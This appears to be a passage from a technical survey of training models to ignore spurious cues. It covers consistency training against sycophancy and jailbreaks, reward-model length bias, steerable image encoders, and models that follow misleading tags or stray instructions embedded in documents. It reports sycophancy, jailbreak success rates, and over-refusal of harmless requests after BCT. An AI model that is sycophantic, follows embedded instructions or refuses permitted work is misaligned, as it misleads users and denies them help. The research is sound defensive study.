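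*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces attention consistency training (AttCT). When a transformer processes a token, each of its many attention heads assigns a weight to every earlier token. These weights form a distribution because they add up to 1. AttCT penalises the distance between each head's distributions on the cued and clean prompts, which trains the model not to shift its attention because of the cue.

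Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) works on how often the model gives the cued answer. The model answers both prompts many times. Let p be the share of answers to the cued prompt that name the cued option, and p₀ the share for the clean prompt. In the version tested by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, each answer to the cued prompt earns a reward of

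−(p − p₀)(y − p),

where y is 1 if the answer names the cued option and 0 otherwise. If the model names B 75% of the time with the cue and 25% without it, answering B earns −0.125 and any other answer earns +0.375. The rewards disappear once the two rates are equal. RMCT constrains only the final choice, so the model's reasoning can still mention the user's suggestion. It is also expensive, at 256 sampled answers per question in this version.

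### How much resistance the training adds

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions where the user prefers a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy when the user made no suggestion.

| Model | Avoids suggested answer: untrained | BCT | ACT | Accuracy without cue: untrained | BCT | ACT |
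|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The open-weight Gemma models gained 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only frontier model in the test, gained 3.2 points from BCT. Its 0.7-point gain from ACT is within the margin of error, and ACT also lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemini already resisted most of these cues, so it had less room to improve. Irpan and colleagues also ran it with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The Gemini results are therefore weak evidence about what consistency training would do for the much stronger models of late 2026.

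Using the model's own answers as targets matters. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers written by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% and it followed the user's suggestions more often than before.

In a separate experiment, Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on cued prompts and replaced its activations at every layer and position with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT is meant to train the model to produce these activations itself, but the trained model avoided the suggested answer only 64% of the time, which suggests that ACT achieves only part of the possible improvement.

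The same methods work against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in role-play or other text to get around a model's refusals. In one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set of these requests.

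Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change where the training text comes from. In BCT, the model learns to copy answers that the developer generated beforehand. In their method, the model writes its own answer y to the cued prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean prompt and scores each token of that answer. Training reduces

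log π(yₜ | cued prompt, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens),

where π is the model in training and π₀ the frozen copy. The difference is large when the model writes something that the original would have found unlikely without the cue.

Across three models, BCT reduced how often the model gave the wrong answer the user suggested from 15.4% to 11.2% of questions, and the new method reduced it to 8.1%. Models sometimes pick the same wrong answer without the cue, and after subtracting those cases, the cue accounted for only 1–3% of answers with the new method. BCT also lowered one model's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the new method lowered them by about 7 at most.

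Some of the strongest published results depend on testing models with cue wordings they saw in training. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, AttCT removed about 98% of the cue's effect on held-out questions, averaged over five models. But Gupta and colleagues point out that those questions used the same cue templates as the training data. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on other wordings and ran the same test, AttCT removed only about two-thirds of the effect.

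### When the clean response is already bad

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it would without the cue, so it helps only if the model's behaviour without the cue is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested it on models they had deliberately made sycophantic. They had fine-tuned these models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, using only examples where the user was right, and the models then confirmed wrong answers too.

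Consistency training then raised the rate of sycophantic answers by an average of 18.8 points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT, although the BCT increase was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani think this happened because the models' responses to clean prompts were already sycophantic, so training reinforced the sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues had avoided this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only prompts where the model refused the clean version.

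Africa and Mani also tested a conventional spurious feature, using restaurant reviews in which words such as "ambiance" predicted the rating during training but not afterwards. BCT reduced reliance on the feature by 13.2 points on average and ACT increased it by 9.5, but neither effect was consistent enough over 20 runs to rule out chance. A method that works on an inserted sentence therefore shouldn't be expected to work on a correlation the model has already learned.

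The training can also affect behaviour the developer never meant to change. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to make Gemma 3 27B stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. This worked, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, so the invariance that helped when users rejected its answers was harmful when they pressed it for dangerous information.

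### Correct cues lose their influence too

The papers that introduced BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT tested them only with cues that named a wrong answer. On these tests, a model that ignores every suggestion scores as well as one that ignores only the wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues compared all four methods on the same data and added cues that named the right answer.

The experiments used two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,213 training questions. Every training prompt had the user's suggestion before the question, and 239 of the suggestions were right. The test used 465 other questions, with the type of cue used in training and five new types, such as a planted earlier answer or a misleading fact. The table shows how often a wrong cue changed an answer that the model got right without the cue.

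| Method | Gemma: trained cue | Gemma: new cue types | Llama: trained cue | Llama: new cue types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods reduced the effect of the cue used in training, but they reduced the effect of new cue types less. RMCT appears to be the best on both models, though its result on Gemma is partly due to a bias towards answer D. After training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will reject most suggestions of A, B or C whether or not it has learned to ignore cues.

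Gupta and colleagues tested whether the models had become selective, using questions that a model got wrong without a cue both before and after training. They inserted a cue before the answer options that named either the right answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model followed each kind of cue before and after training.

| Method | Gemma: right cue | Gemma: wrong cue | Llama: right cue | Llama: wrong cue |
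|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Right and wrong cues lost about the same amount of influence in every row, so the model had mostly stopped responding to suggestions rather than becoming better at distinguishing right from wrong ones.

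Whether this is a failure depends on the use. If a cue really carries no evidence, ignoring it is correct, and losing the lucky hits is part of the price. But real users often know something. A rough calculation shows where the balance lies for Llama with ACT. Alone, Llama got about 55% of the questions right. When the cue came before the options, the model's following of right cues (on questions it got wrong alone) fell 1.42 times as much as its following of wrong cues (on questions it got right alone). So if users are equally likely to be right on both sets of questions, the training raises accuracy only when fewer than

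0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × 1.42) ≈ 46%

of their suggestions are correct. A homework helper for beginners might be below that threshold. A tool for specialists probably isn't, and there a fixed invariance to users' suggestions would make the answers worse.

Larger models may behave the same way. Gupta and colleagues cite Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with targets equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less with users who suggested the right answer.

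### The effect fades when the cue moves

Gupta and colleagues also placed the same cues at four positions in the prompt, only the first of which had appeared in training. The table shows how much each method reduced the model's tendency to follow wrong cues, as a share of its original level. A negative figure means that the tendency increased.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
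|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

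AttCT seemed to nearly solve the problem on Gemma when the cue was in its usual place, but the model still gave up about 86% of the answers it had known when the cue was at the end of the prompt. A developer who tested only the usual place would miss this failure. RMCT on Llama was the only clear exception to it. On Gemma, RMCT's apparent advantage when the cue came after the options disappeared once Gupta and colleagues corrected for the model's preference for answer D.

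Among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT reduced cue-following by 82% when the cue came before the options and by 17% when it came after them. So although cues near the end are stronger to begin with, that doesn't explain the gap. New wordings made much less difference than new positions.

For ACT and AttCT, the likely reason is that each token in a transformer can draw only on the tokens before it. A cue placed before the question can affect how the model processes the whole question, and the training teaches the model to prevent that. When the cue comes last, the model has already processed the question, so the cue affects only the few tokens that remain before the answer.

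Running BCT with cues at all four positions helped with cues at the end of the prompt, where it removed 93% of cue-following on Gemma and 55% on Llama. On Llama, however, the reduction for cues in first position fell from 72% to 38%. BCT was no more selective than before.

### The same attention heads still carry the cue

Earlier work by the same group had identified a few attention heads through which a cue influences the answer. If consistency training had blocked this influence, the remaining errors should arise elsewhere. On the prompts that still produced errors, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of these heads, seven in Gemma and three in Llama, with their values from the clean prompt.

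Replacing these heads corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, compared with 82% for the untrained Gemma and 65% for the untrained Llama. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So these heads can still carry a cue after training, and when a cue does affect the answer, it does so mostly through them.

ACT and AttCT seem to act earlier in the model. Copying one block of attention layers that precede these heads from the trained model into the original reproduced 49–73% of the corrections, while copying the layers after them reproduced at most 8%. In Gemma, the heads attended about a fifth less to the trained cue on questions that ACT or AttCT had fixed, but almost as much as before on questions where the cue still worked. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that training weakens the signal before it reaches the heads.

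There is only weak evidence that an intact route lets the old behaviour return after further training. After a short round of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the trained Gemma models lost 19–45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the untrained models more likely to follow cues, by 10 points for Gemma and 14 for Llama. After subtracting this general increase, Gupta and colleagues found no clear return of the old behaviour.

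### Why the objective rewards ignoring every cue

The lack of selectivity follows from the objective. With output matching, for example, the training minimises the distance between

π(answer | question, cue) and π₀(answer | question).

The target on the right doesn't contain the cue, so the distance is smallest when the model answers as if the cue weren't there, whether or not the cue is true. A model that accepted only good suggestions would have a higher loss than one that ignored them all.

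Including right cues in the training data doesn't change this, because the target is still the model's clean answer. Gemma's clean answer differed from the right cue on 144 of the 239 questions that had one, and Llama's on 114. On these questions, BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion.

Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of making BCT's targets account for whether the cue is correct. The first assumes the cue comes from someone who is right with probability r. It takes the original model's clean distribution, multiplies the cued option's probability by r and that of each of the other K − 1 options by (1 − r)/(K − 1), and samples the target in proportion to the results. With four options and r = 0.8, a cued option's probability rises from 20% to 75%. The second uses the real answers. It keeps the model's clean answer if that is right, uses the cued answer if only the cue is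 right, and drops the example if both are wrong.

| Targets for BCT on Gemma | Fall in following wrong cues | Fall in following right cues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answer | 30.4 points | 38.4 points | 1.26 |
| Cue treated as 50% reliable | 23.4 points | 30.8 points | 1.32 |
| Cue treated as 80% reliable | 19.1 points | 27.6 points | 1.45 |
| Real answers | 22.9 points | 24.3 points | 1.06 |

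Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if the ratio is at most 0.5, and none of these comes close. The new targets mostly weakened the effect of cues overall. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong cues. Training on the real answers made Gemma slightly more selective. On questions it couldn't answer on its own, it followed right cues 21% of the time and wrong ones 11%, compared with 61% and 58% before.

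The training data may also have contained too little to learn from. About 20% of the cues were correct, slightly below the 25% expected from picking one of four options at random. The wording of the cues didn't show which were correct, so the model could judge them only by what it already knew about the question. When it knew nothing that bore on the answer, it had no way to tell whether a cue was correct.

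### Training a model to accept good persuasion

Some methods reward the model for accepting good suggestions as well as resisting bad ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated dialogues in which one model tries to change another's answer, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. They used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. A model trained only to resist became worse at accepting useful persuasion, while a model trained on both kinds learned when to change its answer.

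The training method may matter as much as the data. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Yang and Yeung on which preference optimization taught this distinction but supervised training on the same targets didn't. This fits the poor results from giving BCT the real answers, since BCT is also supervised. Gupta and colleagues also cite *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time. It rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong, and the trained models kept their performance when the cue was right.

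Unlike consistency training, which imposes a fixed invariance, these methods require labels showing which answers are correct, so a developer who wants selectivity has to obtain them. It isn't clear where those labels would come from for questions with no checkable answer, such as whether a poem is good.

### Reward models and features that a prompt can request

Reward models face the same choice between fixed and adaptive invariance, and their mistakes spread to every language model trained on their scores. A developer usually fits a reward model r to people's choices between two answers to a prompt x, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

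P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

If people tend to choose longer answers, or answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to reward length or agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes this as a widely held explanation for sycophancy, but also notes evidence that some models agree with users before any training on human preferences.

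A fixed invariance to length is awkward for a reward model. Suppose two answers about the cause of tides are equally accurate, but one has 40 words and the other has 200. The answers should get the same reward if the user only asked what causes tides, but the shorter one should get a higher reward if the user asked for fewer than 50 words. A reward model that can't detect length would score them equally in both cases, so it couldn't be used to train a language model to keep to the limit.

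The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Irpan and colleagues describe a method by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a linear probe, trained on labelled examples, measures how sycophantic an answer looks. The corrected reward is, in effect, r(x, y) − λs(x, y), where s is the probe's score and λ is a constant. Because λ is the same for every prompt, the penalty pushes towards a fixed invariance. It would also lower the reward for a wedding toast if the probe mistook the toast's warm praise for sycophancy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* uses a penalty to make rewards statistically independent of a feature such as length. This invariance is also fixed if the developer applies the penalty to all prompts.

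*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (January 2026) splits the reward model's representation of a prompt and answer into two parts, one for what should determine the reward and one for irrelevant attributes such as length or sycophancy. It computes the reward from the first part alone. An adversary tries to predict the reward from the second part, and training makes it fail, which keeps useful information out of that part. The paper reports that language models trained on these rewards do better in both mathematics and dialogue.

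This split is meant as a fixed invariance, since the same part of the representation is excluded for every prompt. The design could still allow exceptions, because the relevant part depends on the prompt as well as the answer. For example, it could record that an answer exceeds the requested length if the training comparisons include enough prompts with length limits.

### Pairs that teach when a feature matters

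Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses altered answers to teach a reward model both sensitivity and invariance. It prompts a language model to list the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as accuracy or completeness. It then trains the reward model on two kinds of answer pairs.

A causal pair consists of an answer and a copy in which one relevant attribute is better or worse, and the reward model has to prefer the better one. In a neutral pair, the answers differ mainly in irrelevant ways, and the label is a tie. Crome makes some neutral pairs by putting two answers under an unrelated question, where the qualities that used to separate them no longer matter. If d is the difference between the two rewards and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), the loss for a tie is

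−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

This loss is 0.69 when d = 0 and 1.13 when d is 2 or −2, so training pulls the two rewards together. Neutral pairs therefore teach a reward model to ignore spurious cues, as counterfactual pairs do for a classifier. Giving every response the same score would also minimize the loss on neutral pairs, so Crome needs the causal pairs too. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%.

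Crome's invariance can depend on the prompt because its list of relevant attributes does. For the question about tides with a 50-word limit, the list should include brevity, and a causal pair could then contrast an answer within the limit with one that exceeds it. This works only if the language model's list accounts for the limit. If the model lists the same general attributes for every question, the invariance will be nearly fixed.

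Preference comparisons ordinarily involve different answers to the same prompt. To address length bias, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, add comparisons of the same answer under different prompts. For example, a 200-word answer should score higher under a prompt whose length limit it meets than under one whose limit it breaks.

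A simplified reward shows why this helps. Suppose that

r(x, y) = quality + β × length + γ × fit,

where fit is 1 if the answer respects the prompt's length limit and 0 if it breaks it. When the same answer appears under both prompts, its quality and length cancel, and the difference in reward is exactly γ. The comparison can therefore teach the reward model to enforce a limit without teaching it that long or short answers are better in general. In an ordinary comparison, by contrast, the answer that breaks the limit is usually also the longer one, so β and γ are hard to separate.

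Cai and colleagues report that both reward models and language models trained directly on the comparisons show less length bias and follow length instructions better. Of the reward-model methods described here, theirs depends most clearly on the prompt, because the prompt changes how length affects the score. But it relies on the prompt stating a limit. A request for a week of lesson plans calls for a long answer without mentioning length, and comparisons between explicit limits don't teach the reward model to recognise that.

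## Telling a model in words what to ignore

When a prompt states a length limit, a reward model should change how it treats length for that prompt alone. Users could set other invariances in the same way, by writing "ignore the background" or "disregard the scores next to the options". This is the easiest way to specify an invariance for a single input, and it lets users name features that have no entry in an invariance vector, such as the metal token in the chest X-rays. But it works only if the model follows the instruction, and so far models have done so inconsistently.

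### An image encoder with a text input

Most image encoders cannot take instructions. DINOv2, a widely used encoder trained on unlabelled photographs, mostly represents the most prominent object in a picture, so a photo of a cat in front of a bookshelf is represented mainly as a cat, even if the user cares about the bookshelf. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerViT, a method that adds a text input to such encoders.

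They start from a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes a representation of each one. They freeze it and insert new layers into every other block. In these cross-attention layers, each patch draws information from the words of the prompt, which a frozen language model has already turned into numbers. The result Ẑ is added to the patch representations Z through a gate:

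Z_new = Z + tanh(α) Ẑ,

where α is a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the encoder at first behaves exactly as it did before, and training opens the gate as far as the text helps.

The model is trained on segmentation. It receives an image and a phrase such as "the dog eating a waffle", and has to mark the patches that show what the phrase describes. The data contain 162,000 images and 2.28 million image-phrase pairs, or about 14 phrases per image. The right patches depend on the phrase, so a model that ignores the text will do badly.

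To test the encoder, Ruthardt and colleagues took photographs of six kinds of scene and used an image editor to add one of five objects to each, such as a fruit bowl to a kitchen. Given one kitchen with a fruit bowl and a prompt naming the bowl, the encoder had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. DINOv2 succeeded 43.7% of the time and SteerViT 96.0%. SAM3, a model built to locate named objects, reached 93.3%, but its features did poorly on general image tasks.

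SteerViT also does better when the prompt is more detailed. In a test of recognising one particular object, such as the user's own mug, it scored 27.9% when the prompt was only "mug", slightly below DINOv2's 29.6%. With a full description of the mug, it scored 58.1%, compared with 48.0% for copies of DINOv2 fine-tuned separately for each of 100 objects.

A user can also weaken the text's influence after training by multiplying every α by a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 0 restores the original encoder, and 0.6 gave the best balance between following the prompt and keeping good general features.

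### Attending to one thing without ignoring the rest

These results show that the representation is sensitive to the object the prompt names, but someone worried about a spurious feature needs it to be invariant to everything the prompt doesn't name.

One of the paper's control experiments suggests that SteerViT doesn't become invariant to objects the prompt leaves out. When the prompt named the wrong object, retrieval accuracy fell by 48.3 points, to 47.7%. The fall is evidence that the text controls the features, as Ruthardt and colleagues argue, but an invariant encoder would have scored lower. If the prompt is "blender" and the picture shows a fruit bowl, an encoder that kept only whether a blender is present would treat all the kitchens without one alike, and would pick another fruit bowl at most about 25% of the time. At 47.7%, SteerViT's representation still held about as much information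 on the unnamed object as DINOv2's.

The same thing happened when the prompt was "animal". Pictures of animals moved together, but dogs and cats stayed closer to each other than to birds. This is an advantage for most uses, but a classifier trained on biased data can still use the shortcut.

The wording of the request also matters, because every training phrase names something to find. The prompt "ignore the pasture" would probably direct the encoder to the pasture, so the user would do better to write "cow".

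In *Towards Text-Guided Attribute-Disentangled Multimodal Representation Learning*, Wei, Katakol and colleagues make the distinction explicit. They want an encoder E(I, a) that takes an image I and an attribute a, such as "object", "style" or "background", and is sensitive to that attribute but invariant to the rest of the image. Their method needs no training. They prompt a frozen vision-language model to describe only the chosen attribute, such as the main object, and average the model's internal activations over the words of its reply.

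The first of their two measures is retrieval. Given a picture of a cat and the attribute "object", the encoder should rank pictures of other cats above the rest, whatever their style and background. A perfect ranking scores 100. On artificial images that combine four objects, three styles and four backgrounds, the score rose from 45.6 with a 1-billion-parameter model to 77.6 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The second measure is the similarity between one image's embeddings for different attributes, which should be low.

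Neither measure establishes invariance. If changing the background lowers the similarity of two "object" embeddings by 0.1 and changing the object lowers it by 0.3, every cat ranks above every other animal for a cat query, even though the background still affects the embedding. The second measure is even easier to satisfy. An encoder could add a different fixed vector for each attribute name to the same general representation, which would make an image's embeddings for different attributes dissimilar without removing any information.

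| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SteerViT, finding the named object | Sensitivity to the named object | 96.0%, against 43.7% for DINOv2 |
| SteerViT, attention to the named object in a mosaic of four photographs | Sensitivity to the named object | 50.2%, against 14.3% for DINOv2 |
| SteerViT, with the wrong object named | Invariance to the unnamed object | 47.7%, where an invariant encoder would score 25% at most |
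| Wei and colleagues, retrieval by attribute | Whether the named attribute outweighs the others | 45.6 to 77.6 for one model family |
| Wei and colleagues, similarity within an image | Whether the attribute name changes the embedding at all | Lower is better |

*Omni-Attribute* (2025) trains for both properties. A vision-language model compares two photos and lists the attributes they share and those on which they differ. Training pulls the two embeddings together for a shared attribute and pushes them apart for a differing one. The 23.7 million main pairs come from photo sessions and carry 600,000 distinct attribute labels, so users are not limited to a short list. But two photos from one session usually share many attributes, which makes it hard to learn any one of them separately. *Omni-Attribute* adds seven smaller datasets whose pairs share only one or a few attributes, such as a pose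 or a camera angle.

People evaluated the embeddings by rating pictures that an image generator made from one attribute of a reference image and a written description of everything else. They rated whether each picture showed the attribute (sensitivity) and whether it matched the description, which it does less well when other content leaks in from the reference image. For abstract attributes such as hairstyle and lighting, an image-editing model scored 0.86 for the attribute and 0.61 for the description, because it copied too much from the reference image. Omni-Attribute scored 0.70 and 0.94.

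Some leakage remained. When the researchers asked for Vincent van Gogh's identity, the generated pictures mostly kept his hairstyle too. The researchers leave open whether hairstyle is part of identity. If it is, no amount of training would separate the two.

### A tag that models follow when told to ignore it

Language models already accept instructions, so one sentence might be enough to make them ignore a spurious feature. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested this on a feature that is easy to name. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on 8,000 multiple-choice commonsense questions, each with the right option tagged "(Reward: 5)" and the wrong ones tagged "(Reward: 0)". All the training answers were correct, so the models could learn to solve the questions, follow the tag, or both.

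At test time, Jia and Wu moved the high tag to a wrong option. They repeated the experiment with other words in the tag, training a separate model for each. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong option with the high tag.

| Word in the tag | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Score | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Temperature | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
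| Florp (a made-up word) | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| No tags in training, tested with "Reward" | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |

Without the tags, the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly on average, so a developer who tested only on untagged questions would have seen nothing wrong.

Jia and Wu then added an instruction to ignore the tags. Qwen3 still followed the misleading tag on 291 of 300 questions (97.0%), down from 296 without the instruction, and Gemma followed it on all 300. Versions trained without tags scored 78.0% and 86.3% with the same instruction and misleading tags, so the instruction didn't confuse models in general.

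This result comes from a single wording and one training run per model. It is good evidence that an ordinary sentence can fail badly, but weak evidence about whether a better one exists.

Putting the instruction into every training example didn't help either. The models followed the misleading tag 99.4–99.9% of the time. The tag was still right in every training example, so a model would have given the same answers whether or not it obeyed the instruction, and training could not favour obeying it.

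How often the tag was wrong during training did make a difference. On a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed misleading tags 94.6% of the time if the training tags had always been right, but only 5.3% of the time if they had been right half the time. On mathematics questions, the three models started following the tag when its reliability was somewhere around 86–94%. Models trained with the half-reliable tag could answer 81–87% of those questions without it. So the models seem to have started following the tag roughly when it became more reliable than their own work, although Jia and Wu didn't test this explanation.

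A small number of tagged examples can be enough to teach a model to follow tags. When about 61 of 6,000 training questions had tags, Gemma's accuracy under misleading tags was 47.8%, compared with 81.5% in a separate run with no tags. When a tenth of the questions had tags, accuracy was 8.0%. The models also followed tags they had never seen. Qwen3 followed misplaced star ratings, quality labels and similar marks on 80–98% of questions.

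The models may already have had some of this tendency. A Qwen3 model trained only on general instructions, with no tagged questions, followed the misleading tag 59.7% of the time. Training on untagged questions may suppress the tendency, which would mean that training on tags creates less of the problem than the table suggests. Measuring how often the original models follow the tags would settle this, but Jia and Wu didn't do so.

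### Ignore instructions without the tag training

A fairer test of instructions uses models that nobody has trained to depend on the feature. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short unrelated stories before moral choices. In one of the unpleasant stories, a foul-smelling drunk grabs the reader's sleeve outside a train station. The choice that follows might be whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

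They then added a system prompt telling the model to ignore morally irrelevant context. The table shows how much, on average, an unpleasant story shifted the probability of the moral choice when one option was clearly better.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 points | 32.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.1 points | 5.2 points |
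| GPT-4.1 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |

Pleasant and neutral stories gave similar results. Across all three kinds of story and four models, the shift was larger with the instruction than without it in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by a small amount. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering didn't help much either. In one case, it used the story in its reasoning as a clue to what the person would be in the mood to do.

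GPT-4.1 barely reacted to the stories in these clear-cut cases, so the instruction had little to correct and the result is less informative than it looks. The model was much less stable when judging other people's behaviour, where an unpleasant story in its system prompt raised the probability that it called an everyday action wrong from 55.0% to 86.5%. Shaw and colleagues didn't test the ignore instruction on those judgements.

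### Stray instructions and unrelated prompts

Some irrelevant text looks like an instruction, such as an editor's note reading "output as JSON" left in a document that a user wants translated. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) test such cases in *The Curse of Helpfulness*. Each document contains three stray instructions, and the model passes only if it follows none of them, does the requested task and keeps the format intact. The prompt marks the document as input data but doesn't identify the stray instructions.

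Larger models did worse. Among the Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 37.6% for the largest, with 235 billion. The scoring rule exaggerates the difference somewhat. If the three stray instructions acted independently and caused all the failures, the smallest model would be resisting each one 87% of the time and the largest 72%.

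Su and colleagues think that larger models are more sensitive to hidden structure in a document and so treat more of its contents as commands. As evidence, they measured how unexpected a distracted answer was for each model relative to a correct one. On cases that the largest model had failed, this ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Shaw and colleagues found a weak trend in the opposite direction, with larger models usually less affected by the stories. The two results are compatible because a story about a train station contains no commands to follow.

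Even with stray instructions, larger models don't always do worse. Reasoning hurt the Qwen3 models that use all their weights for every word, which have up to about 32 billion parameters, but it helped the three that use only some of their weights at a time, including the largest. Proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than the open ones, though none was fully robust.

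GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are the most capable models in any of these studies, and newer models have since replaced both. Su and colleagues also didn't test a prompt that names the distraction. The strongest model that was explicitly told to ignore a distraction was GPT-4.1, which is older still. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 follow such an instruction.

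A user can only tell a model to ignore a feature they have noticed. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that had no obvious connection to the task but still changed the model's behaviour. With one set of prompts on the theme of coming first, Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option on 99.7% of questions in a hard science test, compared with 92.2% when the prompt was a plain instruction to always pick the first answer.

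These prompts were the best found in a search over dozens of candidates, and they mostly stopped working when moved to another model or another kind of question. Ordinary irrelevant text is therefore unlikely to have such strong effects. Plain commands also worked far better for some goals. The same model answered with a prime number 65.7% of the time when told to always do so, against 15.4% with the best unrelated prompt. Still, nobody reading a system prompt about being first would think to tell the model not to let the prompt affect which option it chooses.

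### When an instruction can work

An instruction is only one piece of evidence in the prompt about what the user wants, and the other evidence can outweigh it. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses prompts that combine an instruction with worked examples. It models the prompt as evidence about which of several tasks the user has in mind, and proves that the instruction's influence generally shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

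Suppose a prompt for the coloured digits contains an instruction to go by shape and examples from the original training data, where colour, the spurious feature, matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Say the instruction makes "sort by shape" 20 times as likely as "sort by colour". For an ideal reasoner, each example would raise the odds of "sort by colour" by a factor of about 1.15 on average, so 22 examples would outweigh the instruction. If colour and shape agreed in every example, the examples would favour neither and the reasoner would follow the instruction.

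Real models also start out biased toward some features. Si and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models strongly favored some features over others, such as sentiment over punctuation. An instruction could shift which feature they used, but often couldn't overcome a strong bias. These models are long obsolete, but Jia and Wu's result looks like an extreme version of the same problem, in which fine-tuning created the bias.

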